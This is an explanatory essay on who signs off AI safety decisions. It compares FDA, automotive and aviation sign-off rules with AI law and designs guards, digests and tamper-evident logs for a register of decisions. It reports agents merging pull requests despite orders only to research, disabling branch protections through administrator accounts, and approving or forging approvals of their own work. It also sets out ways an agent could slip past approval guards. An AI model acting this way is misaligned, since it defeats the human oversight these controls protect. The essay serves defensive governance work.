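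Documentation follows the same pattern. Before release, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. In it, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to proceed. "Senior leadership reviewed the evaluations and approved release" might well satisfy the last requirement, though it names nobody. Updates need a version number, a date and a list of changes, but no name. Samwald and colleagues call a report "confirmed" once it has received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company usually writes those procedures itself, so under the Code, who must approve depends on the company's own rules.

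Developers must also keep track of their "key decisions" about risk in case the AI Office asks for them. They may compile these on request instead of keeping them in one place. This reduces paperwork, but a file assembled two years later is weaker evidence of what the approver knew when they approved the design.

*California SB 53* (2025) relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they "institute internal governance controls", in the words of the law firm summary in ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. Developers must then publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law also protects employees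 who report certain dangers. A developer that breaks its published framework could face a civil penalty. The law doesn't require the framework to say that the chief executive signs each release, but a developer that includes that commitment must keep it.

OpenAI meets both sets of rules with one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document assigns legal responsibility to two subsidiaries and EU oversight to the board of the Irish subsidiary. It refers readers to OpenAI's existing framework to find out who approves a release.

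Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies who must sign an acceptance of risk or forbids self-acceptance. Neither explicitly requires the approver to be human, presumably because nobody drafting them in 2025 thought it necessary.

### What a signature has to show

In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11, its rule on electronic records and signatures for the companies it regulates, including makers of drugs and medical devices. Under the rule, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

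The last item is easy to overlook. Two agents and one person, the head of safeguards, worked on SD-014, and a register with a single "signed off by" column would not distinguish their roles. Under Part 11, the second agent's check and the head's decision would carry different labels, so a later reader could tell who had confirmed the numbers and who had given approval to go ahead.

A company must also link each signature to its record, so that nobody can cut it out and paste it onto another document by ordinary means. The computer generates a time-stamped audit trail that records when operators create, change or delete something, and a change must not hide what was there before. If an author altered the text of SD-014 after approval, the audit trail would show it.

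The rest of Part 11 is meant to ensure that the name belongs to the signer. A company must verify a person's identity before issuing them an electronic signature. Each signature must be unique to one person, and the company can't reassign it. A signature that doesn't use biometrics must have at least two components, such as a user code and a password. The company must also run the system so that using someone else's signature would take at least two people. The log line for SD-014, "accepted, 12 March, safeguards-team", would fail nearly all of the signature requirements. It has no printed name or time of day, and a whole team shares the account.

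Part 11 governs how people sign the records that other FDA rules require them to sign. One of those rules, 21 CFR 211.186, covers the master record for making a drug, which works like a recipe for every later batch. One person must prepare, date and sign it, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. This is separation of duties, and AI law has no comparable requirement for a decision like SD-014.

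The FDA has enforced Part 11 less strictly than it is written. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it would generally not enforce some parts of the rule, including the specific audit trail requirement, while it reconsidered them. It kept enforcing the parts about signatures, and companies still had to follow the underlying rules on records. The FDA had found that companies were spending heavily to apply Part 11 to systems that posed little risk. An AI developer could avoid the same problem by requiring full signatures only for decisions that loosen a safeguard or accept a serious risk.

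### How far the reviewer must stand from the author

A second signature adds little if the second person isn't free to disagree. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, addresses this by defining four grades of independence for the people who carry out safety reviews and assessments. The right-hand column below applies these grades to SD-014 and assumes that the drafting agent works for the safeguards team.

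| Grade | Who may do the review | Who could review SD-014 |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends a review, and anyone who does it must not be the author | Possibly nobody, since the company could skip the review |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it | A colleague on the safeguards team |
| I2 | Someone outside the author's team, with a different immediate manager | A tester who reports to someone other than the team's manager |
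| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product | An assessor outside the safeguards department whose own managers don't control the release |

The standard requires a higher grade for more dangerous hazards. It rates hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well a driver could control it. The overall safety assessment requires grade I2 for level C and I3 for level D. Brakes and steering often fall under level D.

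The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The release for production is a later step, and its documentation must include the name and signature of the person in charge, the version released and the date. Carmakers therefore have separate evidence of who checked the design and who decided to build it.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 was developed, is stricter at its highest safety level, where the assessor must come from an independent organisation. A large company can use its own unit if that unit has separate management and resources. METR's embedded team comes closer to meeting this requirement than the staff who comment on Anthropic's Risk Report, who would probably not qualify because they work under the same chief executive who accepts the report.

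Software companies more often deal with SOC 2, whose rule on sign-off is much less strict. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an accountant examines how well a service company protects its customers' systems and data. Under one criterion, CC8.1, the company should authorise, document, test and approve changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures before putting them into use. Customers often insist on a SOC 2 report, so many software teams know this requirement better than any safety standard.

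CC8.1 doesn't itself require that the approver be someone other than the author. The company describes its own controls, such as "a second engineer approves every pull request", and the auditor judges whether they satisfy the criterion. In the more thorough type of report, the auditor also checks a sample of changes for the approvals, so a company can't just write a good rule and ignore it. But the auditor would check that SD-014 had an approval, not whether missing three more harmful requests in every hundred was wise.

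### What the Boeing 737 MAX sign-off missed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, with the formal findings of compliance that the law requires. Two of the airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. In both crashes, a flight-control feature called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

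Boeing's own employees had made many of those findings. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates. Under an older arrangement, it appointed individual engineers inside the manufacturer, and they reported to FAA staff. For the MAX, it used a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing selected the representatives, who signed on the FAA's behalf but reported to Boeing managers and depended on Boeing for their careers.

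After an 18-month investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its majority staff published a final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report describes several occasions when these representatives knew of a problem and did not alert the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about 4 seconds. Several representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure.

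The approval also no longer matched the design. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, while the earlier safety assessment had assumed 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers said they had not known. People reviewing MCAS still had the earlier, milder version in mind.

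How much delegation contributed to this is open to dispute. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and worth keeping, partly because manufacturers' engineers know things that a regulator's staff can't. A feature that relied on one sensor would also have been dangerous whoever signed for it. But a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, including the FAA, found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, so that finding doesn't rest on the House majority alone.

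In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and gave it power to penalise managers who interfere with their work. The reform fits the evidence fairly well. The 737 MAX already had plenty of signatures, but the people signing lacked a way to report problems to someone who didn't employ them.

Sign-off at AI developers is less independent than it was at Boeing. Boeing's representatives at least acted for an outside authority that could have withheld certification, while the internal advisers and experts who review a frontier model's risks act for the developer.

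### Which requirements carry over to AI safety decisions

Part 11's rules on what a signature must contain can apply to AI safety decisions almost unchanged. AI doesn't make it harder to record the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, or to tie them to the exact text that the person approved. This takes little effort, and the way the MCAS design drifted from what had been approved shows why the link to a particular version matters.

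The two-person check suits decisions that loosen a safeguard against mass harm, because they are rare enough for a second person to review each one. When two people compare a face with a photograph, one can catch the other's factual mistake. But whether a filter may miss six in every hundred harmful test requests is a judgment, so the second person is useful mainly because they might refuse.

Grades of independence need more adaptation. ISO 26262 bases them on reporting lines, which works for people but not for agents. The agent that drafted SD-014 and the agent that reviewed it have no careers to protect, but they may overlook the same flaw if they are copies of one model, and one person may have written the instructions for both. A company would do better to check whether the reviewer runs on a different model and takes its instructions from someone outside the author's team. Even then,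 an agent's review should count as evidence for the approver rather than as one of the required signatures.

The identity controls transfer least well to sign-off on AI safety decisions. Part 11 protects a signature with a password because, in 1997, the main threat was a thief or a careless colleague. SOC 2 auditors usually look for an approval under an authorised person's account, and an Article 12 log might use only logins to identify the two people who verified a match. Suppose the head of safeguards lets an agent work in her signed-in session, and it approves SD-014 while she is at lunch. The record would show the right name, time and meaning, linked to the right text. Part 11 allows only the owner to use a signature, but an inspector couldn't tell from the record that she had broken this rule.

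Zhao describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside address after a person or program clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The log proves that the interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account, but more logging of the same sort still wouldn't prove what that user understood or intended.

In the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models with access to sensitive resources, as well as spies and disgruntled employees. The Code uses this definition for protecting models from theft and unauthorised access. A company could apply the same precaution to the button that marks a design as accepted, since a register of safety decisions is also a sensitive resource.

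## How can a system stop authors and agents from accepting their own work?

A company can protect its register of safety decisions with a guard, a technical rule that blocks a status change unless set conditions are met. SD-014, the record of a decision to loosen a misuse filter, had no guard, so the agent that drafted it could also have marked it as accepted.

### The rule

A guard against self-acceptance lets a record move from "proposed" to "accepted" only if the accepter:

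- is on the list of people authorised to accept this kind of decision;
- is not the record's author;
- did not direct the agent that wrote it; and
- names the digest of the record's current version.

The list of who may accept records must contain only people. Otherwise two copies of one model could accept each other's records, since neither would have written the record it accepted.

The condition about directing an agent is needed because an engineer can have an agent write a design in a few minutes. The record then lists the agent as the author, and the engineer looks like an independent reader. To catch this, the system has to store who started each agent's session and, where one agent started another, follow the chain back to a person. Some cases are still unclear. If the head of safeguards tells her deputy to cut wrongful refusals and he briefs an agent, she also influenced the design.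 A guard can test only what the system has stored, so it would stop the deputy from accepting the design but allow the head to. Whether she is independent enough depends on reporting lines, which ISO 26262's grades handle better.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document, and it changes if anyone changes the document. The accepter commits to one exact text by naming its digest. The digest should cover the decision, the reasons and the test results, but it must leave out the status field, because writing "accepted" there would otherwise change the digest and undo the acceptance.

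### Running SD-014 through the guard

Suppose the deputy head of safeguards briefed the agent that drafted SD-014. He is on the list of people who may accept filter settings, and he didn't write the draft himself. When he tries to accept the record, the guard blocks him because he started the agent's session, and the record stays "proposed". He may have read every line carefully and be right about the filter, but the guard can't check either.

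On 12 March the head of safeguards opens the record, whose digest begins with 7c1f. She is on the list, she neither wrote the record nor briefed the agent, and her acceptance includes that digest, so the guard lets the change through. The log now shows her name and the digest instead of just "safeguards-team".

On 2 April a colleague tells another agent to tidy the register. The agent finds 0.75 among the alternatives in SD-014, mistakes it for the final figure, and changes the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.75. The digest of the text now begins with b83e. The only acceptance on file is for the text whose digest begins with 7c1f, so nobody has accepted the current text, and the record should go back to "proposed". If the register had frozen accepted records, as CleverAgents' rules require, the edit would have failed, and the digest would be a backup in case the freeze didn't work.

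However, a guard that runs only when someone changes the status would miss the April edit, because the agent never touched the status field. The program that sets the live filter must therefore also compare the digests just before it applies a cut-off. It would find the mismatch and leave the filter at 0.70.

The guard can check only which account was used to accept the record and which digest the acceptance includes. An agent working in the head's signed-in session would pass both checks, so the guard depends on how well the company controls who uses each account.

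### Published rules that separate the author from the accepter

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the condition on authorship. It describes a system for managing the documents that a company's AI agents rely on, such as its purchasing policy. Each document is either a draft or published, and the system gives agents only published ones. Under the paper's proposition of "authorial separation", whoever moves any version *v* from draft to published must be someone other than its author, α(*v*). Even a reviewer with full power to approve documents can't approve a version they wrote. The proposition works as a design requirement, and the paper doesn't prove that an implementation will satisfy it.

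ContextNest enforces this in the software that changes the status, not in the user interface. An interface can hide the "publish" button from an author, but an agent that can send the same request directly to the server doesn't need the button. ContextNest also gives agents a publishing tool, which is subject to the same check.

The proposition covers less than the four conditions do. It applies to "principals", whom the system typically identifies by email address and who don't have to be human. An agent with its own address and a reviewer's role could therefore publish another agent's draft. The proposition also doesn't cover the person who directed the author. Sulpovar and colleagues leave proof of an agent's identity to a later specification.

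ContextNest's rule is also optional. In the default mode, which the paper calls "ungoverned", the system approves each new document as soon as someone creates it. A one-line configuration change turns the rule on, but earlier approvals stay in the history, so a document published before the change may never have had a second reader. The paper's experiments test how well agents find the current version of a document, not whether an author can get around the rule.

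*ADR-172* (2026), a decision record from the software company Netresearch, covers a tool that lets AI agents edit websites. Before an agent changes a page, its run pauses until someone approves the change. During a demonstration, Netresearch noticed that the person who had started a run could also approve it. The company added a switch that makes the server refuse such approvals, even from administrators.

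The person who started a run may still reject it, because a rejection never lets the agent write anything. The same reasoning applies to SD-014, where a rejection would leave the stricter filter in place. It doesn't apply when an author withdraws a proposal to *tighten* a filter, because that leaves the weaker setting in place. A company might want a second person to review those withdrawals too.

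Netresearch's switch does not apply to runs started by a service account, which is an account for programs. Such a run has no human initiator on record, so there is nobody for the check to exclude. If SD-014's register worked this way, the deputy could schedule the agent to draft the record overnight under a service account and accept it himself in the morning. A company can prevent this by naming a responsible person for every service account and treating that person as the one who directed the run.

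### Rules that reserve the decision for people

Some small software projects use the decision record itself to separate what people may do from what AI may do. In chevp-ai-framework's *Architecture Governance*, each record has a provenance block for who proposed the decision, who accepted it, when, and on what evidence. AI may fill in only the "proposed-by" field. Only people may fill in the fields for who decided, who approved and when, and a record may move from proposed to approved only through the "/approve" command. The approved record must also state what the team believed beforehand, what it observed, and why that justifies going ahead. Copying the plan's goal into that space counts as a violation.

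SD-014 would be a better record if it used this form. But the form is one small project's convention, and no published test shows that agents follow it. An agent that can edit the file can type a person's name into "approved-by", and chevp-ai-framework lists this as one way the scheme can fail. The convention also doesn't require the approver and the proposer to be different people.

Another small project, gzkit, also moves a record from proposed to accepted only when a human accepts it, according to its *ADR Lifecycle and Status Mapping*. Agents may then write the person's sign-off into the project's ledger. gzkit's *GovZero Audit Protocol* warns that these entries do not prove the person signed off, a sensible warning for any register in which agents record sign-offs.

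A process described as "human in the loop" may still let an AI settle the decision. AgentArmy's *ARC-ADR-001* (2026), a decision record from a project that runs several agents at once, describes what happens when an agent meets a decision beyond its authority, including a destructive action that needs explicit human sign-off. The agent opens a ticket, and the system labels the blocked work "awaiting-human". Any assignee can then settle the matter by closing the ticket, and assignees can include AI apps such as Copilot and Claude. The system removes the label whoever closes the ticket, a design AgentArmy chose to avoid handling each type of assignee separately. The label would therefore mislead anyone who read it as evidence that a human had decided.

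### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A guard on the status field only controls who can mark a design as accepted in the register. The filter changes in a separate step, when a program applies the new cut-off. An agent with the credentials for that step can change the filter even if the design isn't marked as accepted.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, start from this problem. Their main example is an agent that writes a pull request and also holds the credential to merge it. A person reviews the change somewhere else, but the agent can merge without waiting for the answer. In their design, the agent never holds the credential. A small program called a commit adapter holds it and carries out the irreversible action only after checking the approval in an append-only ledger. The adapter checks four things:

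- **Path.** The steps that the workflow actually took must include the approval required for that route. An approval on another branch of the workflow doesn't count.
- **Policy.** The approval must rest on the version of the policy, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed at the start. Nobody can relax the rules halfway through.
- **Artifact.** The thing that the adapter is about to act on must match the digest in the approval. If the reviewer made an edit, the ledger holds digests of the text before, the edit, and the text after.
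- **Reuse.** If the approval relies on an earlier decision, the new case must be equivalent to the old one, the earlier reviewer's credentials must still be valid, and the ledger must gain a fresh entry. If an automatic rule gave the approval, the checks declared for that rule must have passed.

The ledger also keeps a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw. For SD-014, it could keep the comment that all the harmful test requests were in English, and the version of the record the head accepted.

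This design would stop the agent from changing the live filter on its own, as long as the adapter holds the only usable credential. It doesn't replace the other conditions, because none of the four checks requires the approver to be someone other than the author, and a policy may use an automatic rule in place of a person. It also covers only one decision-maker per approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approvals by several people as an open problem, partly because the system would have to handle conflicts of interest between them.

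Their evaluation tests whether the checks work as specified. They built 999 synthetic workflow plans, some with an approval step that was missing, of the wrong kind, or absent from some routes. The checker accepted all the sound plans and rejected all the faulty ones. They then converted 271,035 existing public records, from reviews of agent-written code, machine translations and writing suggestions, into the ledger's format. The ledger reproduced the right digest in all 252,386 cases where the original content survived, so real reviews can fit the format. But the evaluation did not include an agent trying to get around the adapter or a comparison with an approval system already in use, and the public records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials.

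Reusing a past decision only when the cases matched exactly would have saved 0.9% of the code reviews and 16.8% of the translation reviews. A looser rule also let short translations skip review if their subjects were assumed to be low-risk and they passed some automatic checks. It skipped a further 8.2% of translation reviews, but in roughly 63% of those cases the outcome differed from the human reviewer's. Some of these differences may not be errors, since a reviewer may have just polished a clumsy sentence. Still, a company that wants "minor" filter changes to bypass its head of safeguards should first test its definition of "minor" against decisions she has already made.

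### What code platforms already provide

A team that keeps its decision records in a code repository can build much of this safeguard from the repository's existing settings. Suppose SD-014 is a text file on GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, and changing its status requires a pull request.

The list of authorised people can be a code-owners file, which assigns people or teams to particular files. An administrator can then require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to those files. Manji (2026) recommends listing only people in *Who Approved This?*. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup whose coding agents worked through staff accounts. Giving agents their own accounts isn't enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. If the code-owners file lists only people, an agent can still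 comment on SD-014, but its approval doesn't satisfy the rule. Bashi AI has not yet tested this arrangement.

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, anyone with write access can edit the owners file, so the file needs an owner too. If the file names someone who doesn't exist or lacks access, GitHub doesn't assign that owner. A misspelt name could therefore leave SD-014 with no owner, and approval from any account with write access might then be enough. When a line lists two owners, either can approve alone, so listing two names doesn't ensure two signatures.

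For the digest condition, GitHub can record the exact changes a reviewer approved and dismiss the approval if those changes are later altered, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. A team has to turn this on. A weaker option keeps old approvals but requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub describes this option as a compromise for complicated pull requests with many reviewers, and considers dismissal safer where someone might slip new content into an approved change. Dismissal is also closer to what SD-014 needs, because the head's acceptance would lapse as soon as the cut-off moved.

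GitHub also has a rule about who directed the work, at least for its own coding agent, Copilot. In a repository that requires approvals, a person who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must approve the change, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This rule stopped the deputy. It works because GitHub can identify which changes Copilot wrote and who asked for them, so a team that uses a different agent shouldn't assume that it has the same protection. Teams should also check whether their settings let Copilot's own reviews count as required approvals. This option has been available since September 2026 and is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

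The strictest of these published rules is in SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software from tampering. At its highest level, Level 4, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to the final version of every change on a protected branch. One can submit the change and the other review it, or both can review it. If an agent submitted SD-014 under its own identity, the head's approval would not be enough, because the agent can't be one of the two. The deputy could be the second reviewer, since SLSA doesn't exclude the person who directed the agent. That seems acceptable, because the head would still have to agree.

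SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", meaning automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. One example is Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project relies on. The definition suits a simple bot better than an agent built on a language model, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which one person can write. An agent that drafts safety decisions shouldn't get this exception.

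### Where to keep the rule

The same four conditions can be strong or weak depending on who could change them. The table is ordered from the weakest place to the strongest.

| Where the rule is | Who could change or ignore it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A written instruction | The agent, by not following it, and anyone who can edit its instructions | "AI may only set proposed-by" |
| A check stored beside the work | Anyone with write access, including agents | A script in the repository that compares digests |
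| A platform setting | Administrators, and agents that use their accounts | Required approval from a code owner |
| A separate service | The people who run the service | A commit adapter that holds the only credential |

Written instructions can guide a cooperative agent, but they don't restrict it. Manji recounts that an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests despite orders only to research and report.

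A check stored beside the work is better because it gives the same answer every time, but an agent with write access might edit the script or report a pass without running it. According to GitHub, any person or program with write access can set the result of a required check unless an administrator has specified which app must supply it. The owners file avoids one form of this problem because GitHub reads the version already on the main branch, so an author can't use a pull request to change who must approve it.

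Platform settings can stop an author from accepting their own work, unless the author is an administrator. GitHub's branch protections don't apply to administrators by default, though a team can extend them to cover administrators. An agent working through an administrator's account may also be able to turn the protections off, and Manji found that agents had done so at Bashi AI.

A separate service is the strongest option, but only if there is no other way to take the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. If the deputy's laptop holds a key to the live filter, his agent can bypass the adapter. The researchers suggest giving the adapter a short-lived key for each action, blocking the agent's network access to the systems it could change, or running the agent in a sandbox without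 credentials. A company can combine all three measures.

In ContextNest, the server enforces the rule that authors can't accept their own documents, but the list of approvers and the setting that turns the rule on or off are in configuration files stored with the documents. Someone who could edit those files directly might add a name to the list or turn the rule off without sending the server a publish request.

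For a change such as SD-014, which weakens protection against mass harm, a separate service seems worth the trouble. Platform settings are probably enough for a record about how to name files. Either way, changing the guard or its list of approvers should take two people, because otherwise a single administrator could change the rule and then accept anything. SLSA similarly recommends that erasing a repository's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. It also treats a control as continuous only since it was last switched on, so a company that turns its guard off for an hour should check everything accepted in that hour.

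### What the guard costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. After Bashi AI began working under its approval rule in late September, the platform dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because of later changes, by Manji's count. In 29 of the 106 cases, the later change only brought in other people's work from the main branch. One of the startup's engineers described approving an unchanged pull request again as "close to zero effort", but someone who often re-approves identical text may stop looking for differences. A register can avoid many of these interruptions by computing each digest from one record and its evidence, so that an edit to SD-013 doesn't void the acceptance of SD-014.

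The median time from opening a pull request to merging it also rose at Bashi AI, from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the increase to the approval rule, because the team also started merging changes one at a time, reorganised its tests and worked through a backlog in the same weeks. Even if the rule had caused all of it, a day's wait would matter much less for SD-014 than for ordinary code. The filter would have stayed at its stricter setting and kept wrongly refusing biology students for another day. A proposal to tighten the filter shouldn't have to wait at all.

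Small teams may have nobody to act as the second person. Netresearch left its switch off by default because someone who runs a website alone uses the approval step as a confirmation box. SLSA's Level 2, which requires a reliable history but no second reviewer, is meant for organisations of any size, while Level 4 is meant for those that want strong protection against changes by one person. A lone developer can at least disclose the lack of a reviewer by writing "accepted by the author" in the record. Large AI developers have enough staff for a second reviewer, though very few employees may have authority over a particular safeguard.

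That can leave a record with no one to accept it. Only the head and the deputy are on the list for SD-014, and the deputy ruled himself out by briefing the agent. If the head is on leave, nobody can accept the record. Netresearch warns that an approval can wait indefinitely if the switch is on and nobody else has the right to give it. With three names on the list, one person could brief the agent, another could be away, and the third could still decide. The deputy could also ask a colleague who isn't on the list to commission the draft, but he would then have to stay out of the drafting, or the guard would be checking the wrong person.

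Platforms sometimes weaken review controls when reviewers are absent. According to GitHub, if a reviewer requests changes and then isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. This lets ordinary software work continue, but in a safety register it could let the drafting agent dismiss the head's objection to its own design. Administrators can limit who may dismiss reviews, and for safety records they should allow only people on the authorised list who had no part in the draft. An emergency override needs the same restriction, because an author who could use it alone could accept their own work.

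## What must the audit trail contain to show that a person decided?

A guard checks an acceptance once, when someone makes it. An auditor can't rerun that check a year later and has to rely on the audit trail, the time-ordered record of status changes and approvals. The trail needs enough detail to identify the decision, and nobody should be able to rewrite the trail unnoticed. A company can largely meet these requirements with ordinary software, but showing that no entry is missing is much harder.

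### The fields of a usable entry

The first log line for SD-014 was "SD-014, accepted, 12 March, safeguards-team". A usable entry would look more like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for SD-014 |
|---|---|---|
| Record and digest | Which exact text did someone accept? | SD-014, text 7c1f |
| Old and new status | What changed? | Proposed to accepted |
| Proposer | Who wrote the design, and who directed the writer? | Drafting agent, briefed by the deputy head |
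| Accepter | Who made the decision binding? | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Identity used | Which account or key did the system observe? | Her personal account |
| Agent session | Was an agent working under that account? | None detected |
| Evidence relied on | What did the accepter have in front of her? | Both sets of test results and the comment about English-only tests, each with a digest |
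| Policy version | Which rules gave her the authority? | Sign-off policy, version 2 |
| Time | Did she accept the design before the filter changed? | 12 March, 14:05 UTC |

The accepter and the identity need separate fields because software can detect only which account was used. If a script or a colleague acts for the head, an accurate entry contains two different names, and a single "approved by" column would hide the difference. The agent session field should never be blank, since a blank could mean either that no agent was present or that the system can't determine whether one was.

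The record includes the policy version because lists of authorised people change. If the deputy joins the list in May, a reader who checks his April acceptance against the current list will wrongly conclude that he had the authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues use "Alice approved" as their example of a bad log line because it doesn't identify the text or policy version the approval covers. They also store the version of the software that displayed the evidence. One version of a review screen might show the comment about English-only tests in full, and the next might hide it behind a link.

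A draft standard for AI agents from the IETF (2026), which sets technical standards for the internet, requires a shorter list of seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the action requested, the decision and the time. Identifying the agent separately from the person it acts for is an improvement on most logs. But Zhao points out that the list, which a later version keeps, doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry could satisfy the draft by showing that the head accepted SD-014, without showing whether the text she accepted set the cut-off at 0.70 or 0.75.

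A digest covers only the data it is computed from. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that records the permissions of coding agents and reports a flaw in it. One component joined the parts of a command into a single line before computing the digest, so two commands with different effects received the same digest. A register would have the same problem if it rounded numbers to one decimal place before computing the digest, because cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.74 would both become 0.7.

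### Linking decisions to technical logs

An acceptance is easier to check when it is recorded alongside the company's system logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one trail for both. Software reports technical events, such as the end of a test run or a new setting on a live model. People add three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers (exceptions to a normal control, limited in time or scope) and attestations (statements such as "the evaluation is complete"). The entry for each decision includes its owner, the reason for it and references to the supporting documents.

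Shared identifiers link the two kinds of entry. If the test run, the acceptance of SD-014 and the change to the live filter all carry the filter's identifier, a reviewer can put them in order and see whether the cut-off changed before or after the head accepted it. A company can also enforce an order, for example by requiring every deployment entry to have an earlier approval for the same system.

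The audit trail should include any waivers, because without them a reader can't tell a deliberate exception from an oversight. Suppose the company's policy requires safeguard tests in several languages, but SD-014 had tests only in English and the head accepted it anyway. If she recorded a waiver that runs until 12 June, a later reader knows that she allowed the gap on purpose and when someone has to close it.

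Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source prototype to show that this takes little code. They illustrated its use with invented incidents at a bank and a health system, but did not test it inside an organisation. The prototype takes the decision owner's name from whoever runs the command, so an agent with access to the command line could enter the head's name. The proposal allows for signatures, which a safety register would need.

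### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Good fields are of little use if someone can change them afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain, a log in which the digest of each entry also depends on the digest before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of entry i, h(i) is its digest, and H is the function that computes digests, such as SHA-256. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0), that everyone knows.

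Take a log with three entries. The four-character digests are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original digest | Digest after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes SD-014, text 7c1f | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Head accepts SD-014, text 7c1f | 5e90 | 19fb |
| 3 | Filter cut-off becomes 0.70 | d207 | 88d3 |

In April an agent mistakenly changed the cut-off in SD-014 to 0.75, which gave the record a new digest, b83e. Suppose someone changes "7c1f" to "b83e" in entry 2 to make that text look accepted. The program that sets the live filter compares the record with the acceptance on file, and the two would match.

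An auditor recomputes the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives a41c. The altered entry 2 gives 19fb, but the log has 5e90 stored beside it, which exposes the edit. If the forger replaces 5e90 with 19fb, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which now gives 88d3 while the log still has d207. A different false text that produced 5e90 would hide the edit, but *QCIVET* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of quantum computing pipelines, explains that this would take a collision (two texts with the same digest), which nobody can feasibly find for SHA-256.

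But the forger can also replace d207 with 88d3. Every link is then correct, and the false log passes the same check as the true one. In a longer log the forger has to recompute every later digest, which a computer does quickly. A hash chain therefore protects a log only against people who can alter an entry but not the rest of the file, so it doesn't protect the log against whoever writes it.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs that AI agents produce, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. An administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the rest. Mixing a secret key into the digests helps against an intruder who has access to the log but not the key, but it doesn't help against an administrator who has both.

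### What an outside checkpoint adds

The remedy is to give a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest digest and the number of entries, to someone the log's writer doesn't control. If an outsider received "3 entries, d207" on 13 March, a log whose third digest is 88d3 can't be the one the company had that day. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) states the general requirement that whoever keeps the log must be able to prove it is consistent with its earlier versions.

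A checkpoint can also reveal that entries are missing from the end of the log, which a chain alone can't do. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still link correctly, and the log looks just as it did before those 50 were added. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries with an outside checkpoint taken at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows from another source how long the log should be.

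Entries newer than the last checkpoint are unprotected. This is awkward for a log that gains thousands of entries an hour, but a register of safety decisions may gain only a few acceptances a week, so the company could send out a checkpoint after each one.

Checkpoints also help expose backdating. Suppose the company discovers in June that nobody accepted SD-014, and the head signs an acceptance dated 12 March. Her signature is genuine, so it will verify. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a proposal for an internet standard, that individually signed records can still be deleted, reordered or created after the fact. An outsider with a checkpoint from the end of March could show that the acceptance wasn't in the log then.

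Someone has to hold the checkpoints, and *QCIVET* lists a public log, a timestamping service and a blockchain as options. An AI developer could also send them to its embedded evaluators, such as METR at Anthropic. The developer would have little reason to redact them, since a digest and a number reveal almost nothing about the underlying entries.

One holder may not be enough, because a company could keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience. *Can I Get a Witness Network*, from transparency.dev, describes groups of outside witnesses who make sure that everyone sees the same log. The witnesses don't check the content of the entries, so they would also vouch for a log that contained a false acceptance.

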